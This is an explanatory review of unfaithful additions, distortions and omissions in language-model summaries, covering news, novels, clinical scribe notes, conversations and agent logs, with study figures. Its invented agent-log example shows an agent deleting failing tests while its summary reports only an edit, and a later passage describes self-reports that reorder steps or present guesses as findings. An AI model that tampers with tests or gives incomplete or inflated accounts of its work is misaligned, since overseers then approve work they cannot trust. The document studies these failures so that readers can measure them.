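# Unfaithful and missing content in language-model summaries of long documents and agent logs

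## What counts as an error in a summary

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one, called the source. The source may be a news article, a contract, a meeting transcript or a record of what a program did. Early systems were mostly extractive, meaning that they copied sentences from the source unchanged. Abstractive systems write new sentences, as the large language models behind current chatbots normally do. Abstractive summaries read more smoothly and can combine material from distant parts of the source, but they can also contain statements that the source does not support or leave out what the reader most needed.

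Summaries have become especially important for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent log records the agent's tool calls and their outputs in order. Logs can be very long, so many users read only the self-report, the agent's final message describing what it did. Agents also depend on summaries to keep working. Every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, a summary can replace the earlier part, a step known as compaction.

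A claim is one statement in a summary, small enough that a checker can judge whether the source supports it on its own. The sentence "Goldsmith won 70% of the 9,227 votes and beat three rivals" contains at least three claims: his share of the vote, the number of votes, and the number of rivals he beat. A source fact is one statement that the source establishes and that a checker can look for in the summary. The checker may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that receives the summary with its source and reports errors.

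### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful when the source supports every claim in it, and factual when every claim is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries with expert annotations, illustrates the difference with a passage stating that water has a smell. Summarizing that passage with "water is odorless" would be factual but unfaithful. Conversely, if a faulty test program wrongly prints that all tests passed, a summary that repeats the result is faithful to the log but wrong about the software.

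Researchers use the word "hallucination" for failures of both factuality and faithfulness, which has caused much confusion. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* for testing the two separately because they require different sources. Checking factuality requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which authority to trust. Checking a summary's faithfulness requires only the text that the model received. Faithfulness is therefore the more practical standard for agent logs, since reference works don't record what an agent did.

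### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The usual division of unfaithful content goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020). Maynez and colleagues used BBC news articles, each paired with the journalist's one-sentence introduction. The summarizing system received the article without that introduction and had to write its own one-sentence summary.

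One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Member of Parliament, had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It also mentioned Sadiq Khan, the Labour candidate, and Boris Johnson, the mayor at the time. One system's summary described Khan as "Former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office, but it does not say that he had held it. This is an intrinsic error, a claim that uses material from the source but misrepresents it. Another system's summary referred to "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP, a rival party, but never uses the name Nigel. The name is an extrinsic error, one that adds material the source neither states nor implies.

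Extrinsic material can also be correct. A third system placed the contest in 2016. The year is correct and appears in the opening sentence of the BBC article *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, but not in the text the system received. The same summary sentence also contained a false addition, giving the candidate's name as "Zac Goldwin".

To find out how common such content was, Maynez and colleagues collected five summaries of each of 500 articles: one from each of four systems, plus the journalist's sentence. Three trained annotators read every summary and marked any words the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word as intrinsic or as extrinsic. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count against a summary.

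Even under this rule, 73.1% to 79.3% of summaries contained hallucinated content, depending on which of the four systems wrote them. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries, and intrinsic ones in 16.9% to 19.9%. All four systems were small networks trained only for this task and have long been superseded, so these rates don't indicate how often current models hallucinate.

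Annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the sentences journalists wrote, about the same rate as in the machine-written ones, but intrinsic errors in only 7.4%. Journalists know things that the body of the article does not repeat, and they put them in the opening line. Systems trained on pairs of article bodies and opening lines received many examples of adding material but often lacked the knowledge to add it correctly.

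In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each hallucinated system summary was true. The study concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic content was erroneous. For the best system, 64.1% of summaries contained extrinsic content. Those that all three annotators also judged true made up 6.6% of its total, or about one in ten of the summaries with additions. The test was demanding because annotators judged the whole sentence, so a summary with a correct "2016" was still judged false if the candidate's name was wrong.

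*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reports a very different result with a finer unit. It tested a newer system, BART, on the same BBC dataset and labeled individual names, dates and numbers. Of 2,838 such items in 800 summaries, 15.5% were unsupported but true and 14.8% were unsupported and not verifiably true, so about half of the additions were correct. The two studies used different systems and units, so they do not contradict each other, but the "over 90% erroneous" figure clearly does not apply to all machine summarization.

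### The dispute over harmless additions

Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus in the field on whether a summary may contain true information from outside the source. They favored allowing it where it improves the summary, since human summarizers also draw on background knowledge. Cao and colleagues agreed. In their example, an article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the system's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps readers who have never heard of him. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that correct additions could improve a summary.

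Other evaluators are stricter, though they still leave the judge some discretion over what counts as an addition. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks models by how closely their answers keep to a supplied document. The models are told to use only that document, and a single unsupported informative claim fails the whole answer, although claims that "do not require grounding" may pass. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for models that judge conversation summaries. The checklist also bars outside knowledge, but it accepts a reasonable reading of the conversation.

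As a compromise, Bao and colleagues let annotators label an unsupported passage "benign" if common knowledge or logic backed it and a reader would find it acceptable. Which passages count as errors affects how models rank. On their deliberately difficult test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had unwanted hallucinations in 49.2% of its summaries and ranked fourth of ten. When questionable and benign passages counted as well, its rate rose to 83.6% and it fell to joint seventh. However, the annotators agreed poorly on what was benign. Experts can usually agree on whether a source supports a claim, but they differ on whether a reader would accept an unsupported one.

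Readers can't tell true additions from false ones just by reading the summary. In the BART summaries, an unsupported name or date had roughly an even chance of being correct. A quick search can settle the matter for a public figure. For an agent log, there is often nothing to search except the log itself, and a reader would have no reason to question an added "the tests passed". Agent logs are therefore better suited to the stricter convention of counting every unsupported addition as an extrinsic error and assessing its harm separately.

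The dispute also affects the definitions, so the same word means different things in different studies. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, reserves "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls an error intrinsic if a checker can detect it from the input and output alone, and extrinsic if detecting it requires further information. Bang and colleagues redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the model's training data. The table applies four of the definitions to the correct but unsupported "2016".

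| Work | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Where "2016" falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents material in the source | Adds material that a reader cannot infer from the source | Extrinsic, and factual |
| Bao and colleagues | Contradicts the source | Has no support in the source and is not factual | Benign, so neither |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Conflicts with the training data | Intrinsic |
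| *Large Language Models Hallucination* | Contradicts the source | A reader cannot verify it against the source | Extrinsic |

The description of Khan as a former mayor could also be classified either way. Maynez and colleagues count it as intrinsic, but the article does not deny that he once held the office, so a definition based on contradiction might count it as extrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across hallucination benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods". Two different rates of extrinsic error may therefore reflect different definitions rather than a difference between the models.

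### Omission and distortion

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a missing fact counts as an error, called an omission, only if the reader needed it. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal text, similarly defines omission in terms of essential facts. In its example, the simplified version of a clause leaves out the maximum coverage amount.

Leaving content out of a summary is an error only if that content was needed, and a measure that ignores this condition will misjudge summaries. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tested a text-similarity model whose training rewarded near-complete retention of facts. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, its scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with expert ratings of consistency, compared with 0.21 for the model it was built from, probably because it marked down sound summaries for being selective.

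Many faithfulness checks disregard omissions entirely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a model judge used in production to check AI-written clinical notes. Under these instructions, information in the transcript but missing from the note is not an error, and the judge must not flag it. This is a defensible way to test only whether the transcript supports what the note says, but a note can then pass even if it omits a patient's allergy.

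Both questions apply when the missing item is a qualifier. The London article described Khan as "likely" to be Goldsmith's main rival. If a summary reads "Goldsmith's main rival is Khan", the missing word is an omission, and the remaining claim is a distortion because it is stronger than the article supports. A distortion is an intrinsic error that changes the strength, scope, order or status of something in the source. In a self-report, an agent might change the order of its log by placing a test run after the last edit when it came before, or change the status of a guess at the cause of a crash by reporting it as a finding.

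Several evaluators treat lost qualifiers as a separate category of error. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists "Omission of Qualifiers" among the errors its test documents are meant to provoke, and gives the difference between "may acquire" and "will acquire" as an example. The checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* covers whether a summary preserves negations, conditions, qualifiers and exceptions.

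Missing context can make a summary misleading even when every word comes from the source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked annotators to examine 1,600 summaries from 16 extractive systems. These systems only copied sentences or parts of sentences, yet 30.3% of the summaries had at least one problem that could mislead. One article covered an expedition to remove trash from Mount Everest and separately mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died attempting the peak. The summary placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", wrongly implying that they died cleaning up trash. The more common faults were milder. In 15.4% of summaries, a pronoun or similar reference had no clear antecedent, and in 10.7%, a connecting word such as "but" had nothing to connect to. It is debatable whether these faults count as unfaithful, and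 the study treats them as less severe.

Not every lost qualifier matters equally. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, offer a usable scale. They study reports that agents write after reading many documents, and use the term smoothing for conclusions that are more decisive than the evidence allows. Their model judge looks for the smallest repair that would make a claim faithful:

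1. The claim can stand as written.
2. It needs an added caveat, but the takeaway is largely unchanged.
3. Its scope, certainty or comparison must change, and a reader of the original would have drawn a materially different conclusion.
4. The overall conclusion must be substantially narrowed or made explicitly mixed.
5. The central takeaway must be replaced.

The score rises from two to three when a tolerable omission becomes a material distortion. One claim that scored three was about making AI models run faster. The cited documents showed that each of three techniques could reduce costs in particular settings. The report concluded that the techniques together would keep a very large model fast, but the evidence included no test of this. A checker who verified the parts one at a time would have missed the error.

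The scale still requires judgment. When two people scored the same 73 claims, they chose the same number for 58% and came within one point for 96%. People can evidently tell a small loss from a serious one, but a one-point difference in scores is weak evidence of a real difference in severity.

### Precision and coverage

Two quantities turn these definitions into measurements. Precision deals with what is in the summary:

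precision = supported claims / all claims

Coverage deals with what the reader needed from the source. Each needed source fact receives a weight for its importance, or equal weight if nobody has assigned any:

coverage = sum of the weights of the source facts stated / sum of all weights

A short invented log shows how far the two can diverge:

- Source facts and weights: the agent edited the billing module (1); three tests then failed (9); the agent deleted those three tests (10).
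- Summary: "The agent edited the billing module."
- Precision = 1/1 = 100%. Coverage = 1/(1 + 9 + 10) = 5%.

The summary is entirely faithful, and its reader would probably approve the work. Evaluators have had to guard against faithful but inadequate summaries from the start. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that a system could satisfy an automatic test of support by copying the first sentence of the source. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a request to summarize why a company's revenue fell gets the answer that the company had faced challenges that affected its revenue. This answer is fully supported by the document but useless. They use a separate model judge to disqualify answers that do not address the request. This removes the worst cases, but the judge only tests relevance, pass or fail, so an answer can pass while leaving out something important.

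Precision is also different from the share of summaries that are faithful, and published figures may use either. A summary is faithful only if its precision is 100%. If each claim in a twenty-claim summary had a 95% chance of support, independently of the others, only about 36% of such summaries would be faithful. The ranking by Jacovi and colleagues scores whole answers, so it is much stricter than a count of claims would be. Its scores also depend on the checker. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version with the same prompts but different model judges, so a model's score can differ between versions even if the model hasn't changed.

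Coverage takes more work to check than precision, because someone must go through the source and list the facts the summary should have contained, not just verify the claims it makes. This is one reason missing content is harder to find. Someone must also choose the weights, which depend on the reader. For an engineer who approves code, the deleted tests in the invented log deserve nearly all the weight. An accountant who wants to know which modules changed this month might give most of the weight to the edit, and the same one-sentence summary would then have high coverage.

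## How often summaries add, distort and drop content

Recent language models leave out much more than they invent. In a large test of conversation summaries by 28 models from 2024 and 2025, 4% to 9% of a model's claims had no support in the source. The summaries missed 18% to 58% of the facts that evaluators considered essential.

Error rates vary by source because novels, medical consultations and scientific papers are difficult in different ways. They also depend on how researchers count errors. A published rate may be a share of claims, summaries, facts the summary should include, or all the errors reviewers found, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which. For example, a product whose errors are 80% omissions may still omit very little if it makes few errors.

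### Conversations

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 conversations for *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, with 300 each from everyday chats, broadcast interviews, film and television scripts, customer service, medical consultations and meetings. The conversations ran from 128 to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each model received the same instruction, "Summarize the above conversation", with no guidance on length or audience.

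The study measured both quantities from the previous section. Its "completeness" score is coverage with every fact weighted equally. Gemini 3 Pro, a model outside the 28, listed the key facts of each conversation and then reviewed its own list, and four of the researchers decided which rejected facts to restore. The final lists contained 27,631 key facts, about 15 per conversation. The "faithfulness" score is average precision. Another outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the summaries into 1.1 million claims, about 22 per summary, and checked each one against the conversation.

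| Model | Key facts stated, all conversations | Claims supported, all conversations | Key facts stated, meetings | Claims supported, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 96.4% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73.0% | 95.0% | 62.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 96.0% | 61.6% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 96.3% | 36.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 96.1% | 27.6% | 97.3% |
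| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 42.2% | 93.3% | 19.2% | 96.9% |

The share of claims that are supported barely changes from the top of the table to the bottom, while the share of key facts covered falls by half. GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) have statistically indistinguishable faithfulness scores, but GPT-5 misses 18.3% of key facts and GPT-4o misses 40.4%. The contrast between support and coverage is sharpest in meeting summaries, where nearly all of GPT-4o's claims are supported but almost two-thirds of the key facts are missing.

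Most models wrote their least faithful summaries from everyday chats, even though these were the shortest conversations, at 215 tokens on average. GPT-5 scored 93.1% for faithfulness on chats and 98.2% on meetings, which averaged about 10,000 tokens. Long input is therefore not the only cause of unsupported content. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models invent more when the conversation is informal and open-ended.

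Some of the models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which mainly improves coverage. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B stated 68.9% of key facts, compared with 59.8% for the non-reasoning version, but a slightly smaller share of its claims were supported (93.9% compared with 95.3%). The study concludes that reasoning increases the risk of hallucination, but the effect is small and not universal, since the two versions of GLM-4.6 tied at 95.5%.

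The support figures are approximate because a model judge produced them, so gaps of half a point between models mean very little. Against human labels, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, which is the average of how often it accepts supported claims and how often it catches unsupported ones. It rejected only about one claim in twenty overall, so it can't have wrongly rejected many supported claims. The shortfall must come mostly from unsupported claims it missed, and it probably misses at least a fifth of them.

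The coverage figures depend on a generic idea of what matters, and a model can score higher by writing more. Padding alone doesn't explain GPT-5's score, since 80.5% of its sentences contained a key fact, compared with 76.1% of GPT-4o's. A reader who asks for three sentences should still expect much lower coverage than the table shows.

### Books

Paying people to read a novel just to check a summary is expensive. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this cost in *FABLES* by recruiting 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 books averaged 121,000 tokens and were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each of five models summarized every book in pieces and merged the results into a summary of about 600 tokens. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims for the readers to judge. A reader took about 11 hours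 to judge the five summaries of one book.

Claude 3 Opus did best, with 90.9% of its claims faithful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo reached about 78%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 71.5% and Mixtral 68.7%. The readers could also mark a claim as partly supported, so the error rate depends heavily on whether those claims count as errors. They judged 2.1% of Claude 3 Opus's claims unfaithful and 6.7% partly supported, compared with 11.5% and 17.2% for Mixtral. Only five summaries in the collection had all their claims judged faithful.

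Most of the unfaithful claims concerned the state of a character or relationship (38.6%) or an event (31.5%). In one summary, a woman's former boyfriend becomes a murder suspect because the killings are so meticulous, whereas in the book he becomes a suspect because he had abused her. A quick search of the text would not expose this intrinsic error, since the boyfriend, the murders and the suspicion all appear in the book. Like this one, about half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute.

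Kim and colleagues also sorted the readers' general comments on each summary into types. Readers complained of missing content in 52.0% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65.4% to 84.6% of those by the other models. The missing content included events, characters, details, relationships and themes. Depending on the model, a third to two-thirds of summaries lacked a key event, and 16.7% to 38.5% lacked a significant detail. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left a crucial character out of 23.1% of their summaries. Readers also reported a form of distortion, events in the wrong order, in at least a third of every model's summaries.

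These omission rates are minimums. Nobody asked the readers to list every missing fact, so a summary was counted as incomplete only if its reader happened to mention a gap. The rates also don't measure how much each summary omitted, so they can't be compared with the coverage scores for conversations.

In 2024, models could not check summaries of novels well enough to replace people who knew the books. Kim and colleagues tested models as checkers on 723 claims about seven of the books, including 69 unfaithful ones. They scored each checker with F1, which is high only if the checker finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus, scored 58.2% on unfaithful claims when given the entire book for every claim. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.6% with the entire book and 24.9% with only passages retrieved by a search.

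All five summarizers are now old. The closest newer figures for fiction come from the scripts in the conversation study, which average about 12,900 tokens, roughly a tenth of a novel. GPT-5's summaries of these scripts included 75.1% of the key facts, and 97.1% of the claims in the summaries were supported. The improvement over 2024 may not extend to whole books, because the scripts are much shorter and a model judged the summaries.

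### Clinical notes

Much of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where products called ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. In three audits with human reviewers, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

The highest figure comes from Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. People trained to act as patients took part in 14 simulated consultations, and ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes from each transcript. Clinical experts listed the elements a good note should contain, and two raters checked the 42 notes against the lists. They found 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions, 10.5% additions and 3.2% incorrect facts. One pneumonia note left out the recommendation to admit the patient to hospital. Only 53% of elements were correct in all three notes from the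 same consultation, so the information a reader misses depends partly on which note the model produces.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of simulated consultations to four commercial scribes and one free one. Omissions averaged 76.3% of errors. The study reused the cases and checklists from the ChatGPT-4 work, so the two results do not independently confirm each other. The four commercial products left out 13.3% to 18.7% of the key elements their notes should have contained and got 0.9% to 1.9% wrong by adding or altering something. The free product left out 34.1% and got 6.9% wrong.

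Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial AI scribes in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. Medical residents read scripts of real consultations aloud with a researcher playing the patient, then looked for errors in the draft notes without a checklist. They found 127 errors in 44 notes, or 2.9 per note. Omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

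The gap between 2.9 and 23.6 errors is probably due in large part to the checklist. With a checklist, every absent item counts as an error, whereas residents report only the gaps they notice and consider worth mentioning. But the checking method can't explain everything, because Biro's two products were checked the same way and their omission shares still differed by 29 points, largely because a quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text.

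A newer and larger study found a very different mix of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026, producing 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed the 5,898 that Opus 5 had rated important enough, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived represent roughly 265 distinct errors, because different searches often found the same one.

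At least one verified error appeared in 31.3% of notes. Wrong content made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. In one consultation where the recording did not capture the patient's name, a scribe gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Some clinics give their scribes a patient record, which might prevent such errors. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

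Omissions make up a low share of the confirmed errors mostly because of how candidates were reviewed. The search for omissions produced 1,284 candidates, the most of the eleven searches for specific kinds of error, but the reviewers upheld only 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of the candidates for fabricated content. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by checking the transcript, but confirming an omission also requires judging whether the fact belonged in the note. The reviewers also accepted a fact stated anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading, which explained 10 of 40 rejected omissions in a sample. If the reviewers had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the most common kind of confirmed error.

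Fox and colleagues also tested how much the review instruction mattered. For 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, they told the stricter reviewing model to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It then upheld 79.0% of the candidates, up from 9.3%, and the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Under the original strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found errors in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.

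Clinicians seem to apply a standard closer to the lenient one. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples, and one upheld 20 of 21 verified errors while the other upheld 12 of 12. Between them, they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in those samples to be errors. They may tend to agree with whatever someone flags, but if not, 31.3% is an underestimate. The census therefore does not show that scribes in 2026 omit less than earlier ones.

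Omission rates are more similar when studies use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes. They compare this with a pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. In another study they describe, researchers with ties to a vendor had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. The percentages look small because a consultation contains many sentences, and a note doesn't need to include most of them.

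Incorrect details can outnumber omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used both video and audio to record simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 data points, it recorded 36 incorrectly and left out 10. Medication histories have a fairly fixed set of items, such as a drug's name and strength, so it is easier to know what to record. The camera could also capture details that nobody read aloud.

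Clinicians also leave facts out of their notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to the census, compares clinicians' reference notes with the transcripts. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies in a British set of consultations and 7.1 in an American set, and missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the British notes. These counts use a different standard from the census, which had no human-written notes for comparison, so they can't show whether scribes do better or worse than the clinicians they assist.

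### Distorted findings and broader conclusions

Few of these studies count distortions separately. The rest usually put them under "wrong output" or "partly supported", which hides some of the most serious errors. The only error that Anderson and colleagues rated as carrying a risk of death was a distortion. A clinician treating pneumonia with sepsis had ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic. The free scribe's note described admission as something to consider and made antibiotics conditional on a confirmed infection.

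*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports feedback from ten physicians on summaries of patient records. Their 147 sets of comments were mostly positive. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But one summary described a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe", which could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment.

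The census probably undercounts distortions even more than omissions. Its reviewers upheld only 4.5% of candidate errors in which a scribe had recorded a plan or possibility as done or definite, the lowest rate of any category. In one upheld error, the note recorded a heart tracing as already performed when the clinician still had to arrange it. Two groups of these findings contained 46 errors, and the study graded 44 of them critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety.

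Summaries of scientific papers can state broader conclusions than the research justifies, such as that a treatment works when the paper reported only that it worked in the patients studied. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models against the original texts for this kind of overgeneralization. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases.

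Summaries from most of the ten models contained broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt explicitly asked for accuracy. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, so upgrading may not fix this error. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are.

These rates look much worse than the result in the conversation study, where 96.3% of GPT-4o's claims were supported. This is partly because they count errors per summary rather than per claim. If 3.7% of claims were wrong independently of each other, about 56% of 22-claim summaries would contain at least one error. It also matters which claim is wrong. A summary of a paper may report the method, sample and numbers accurately but overstate the conclusion, which readers are most likely to remember and repeat.

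### Rates by type of source

Fewer usable rates exist for omissions than for unsupported content, partly because researchers have given omissions less attention. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter searched the 2025 papers of ACL, a major language-processing conference, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, another such conference, the counts were 64 and 1.

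The table keeps each study's own unit, so only figures with the same unit are comparable, and even then differences in checking remain.

| Source | Study | Models or products | Unsupported or wrong content | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Zhou and colleagues | 28 models from 2024 and 2025, up to GPT-5 | 3.6% to 9.0% of claims | 18.3% to 57.8% of key facts |
| Novels | Kim and colleagues | Five models in use in early 2024 | 2.1% to 11.5% of claims, plus 6.7% to 17.2% partly supported | Complaints about 52.0% to 84.6% of summaries; share of needed facts not measured |
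| Consultations | Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 13.7% of errors | 86.3% of errors |
| Consultations | Biro and colleagues | Two scribes, published January 2025 | 11% and 21% of errors | 83% and 54% of errors |
| Consultations | Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes, December 2024 to February 2025 | 0.9% to 6.9% of key elements, not counting those partly correct | 13.3% to 34.1% of key elements |
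| Consultations | Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, June and August 2026 | 62.8% of verified findings | 23.1% of verified findings; 15.4% of notes |
| Scientific papers | Peters and Chin-Yee | DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B | Conclusions too broad in 26% to 73% of cases | Not counted separately |

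## Where in a long input and a long summary the errors fall

Models often summarize the middle of a long source less faithfully than its beginning and end. Unsupported claims tend to cluster near the end of a summary, and each further round of summarizing can drop needed facts. A checker with limited time can use these patterns to decide where to look first. But most of the effects are only a few percentage points, and most of the tests used models from 2024, so the patterns don't justify skipping the rest.

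### The middle of the source

Researchers first noticed in question answering that models did best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether the same is true of summarization. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models 100 inputs from each of five datasets of news and scientific writing. Most inputs had five documents or sections. For a sixth dataset, SummHay, whose inputs each contain 100 documents and about 88,000 words, they reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

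A small checking model matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it. The researchers then compared the support scores for documents in different positions. This method penalizes a summary for making unsupported claims about the middle document, but not for saying little about it.

On most datasets, scores were lower for documents in the middle of the input than for those at the beginning or end. The Mixtral models mainly scored higher on documents at the beginning. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude Opus scored lower on the middle, but Gemini scored higher there.

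The checking model was not very accurate. Its balanced accuracy against human labels was 84.8% on PubMed medical papers, 62.3% on arXiv papers and 56.6% on news, compared with 50% for guessing, so the PubMed result is the most trustworthy. GPT-4o produced the same U-shaped pattern when used as the checker on a subset of the summaries.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o summarized versions of the input with the most important documents at the beginning, middle or end. The table gives the faithfulness scores out of 100.

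| Dataset | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews (news) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (abstracts) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| arXiv (papers) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (papers) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Summaries scored lowest with the important text in the middle of the input in only two of the five datasets. For the scientific papers, the middle was slightly better than the other positions, although shuffling a paper's sections also disrupts its argument. Position had by far the largest effect on SummHay, where summaries scored 21.9 points higher with the important documents last than with them first.

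Input length may explain that result. When Wan and colleagues added a paper's sections one at a time, the summaries became less faithful at first, then more faithful beyond a certain length. They suggest that a model shifts its focus to later material once the input is long enough.

The usual explanation for positional bias involves attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. According to the review in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), models give tokens at both ends of the input too much weight regardless of relevance. The first few tokens can also act as "attention sinks", receiving a lot of attention even when they carry little meaning.

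Simple instructions only partly correct the bias. When Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to pay attention to the middle, the middle document's score improved on arXiv papers and on one news dataset. On PubMed, telling it to focus on the beginning improved the middle document's score more than telling it to focus on the middle, so the model was evidently not following the instructions reliably. Summarizing the documents in every order and combining the results did worse than the plain prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge also shifted by up to 7.8 points when the order of the source changed, so the researchers recommend checking a summary against each document separately.

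Tests from 2026 show that the bias against the middle of a long input persists, but depends on the task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) varied the order of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Scores on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, typically changed by less than 0.02. But word overlap can miss a distorted claim, and with only a handful of articles, little text falls in the middle. *MGAL* (2026), which tests long-input skills other than summary faithfulness, found the lowest accuracy in the middle when models had to recover words or paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to restore a missing sentence.

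### The end of the summary

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied how errors vary with position in the summary rather than position in the source. Four smaller models summarized Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The prompt asked for either a summary of 100 to 200 words or a long one of up to 30% of the article's length. They divided each summary into fifths, split its sentences into claims, and used a checking model to score the article's support for each claim from 0 to 1.

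In GPT-4o mini's long summaries of 8,000-token articles, the first fifth scored 0.76 and the last fifth scored 0.61. The table shows, in hundredths, how far the last fifth fell below the average of the other four fifths, averaged over the eight article lengths.

| Model | Drop in short summaries | Drop in long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
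| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as summaries get longer. By this measure, it does for Llama and Qwen but not for GPT-4o mini or Mistral. Llama's support scores also fell at the end of its summaries of scientific papers and government reports. The Llama averages here come from the paper's appendix because the main text prints GPT-4o mini's scores under Llama's name.

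The researchers compared Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones to test whether support drops because summaries naturally put their best-supported material first. Support for the human summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, whereas support for Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. The structure of summaries alone therefore doesn't explain the drop.

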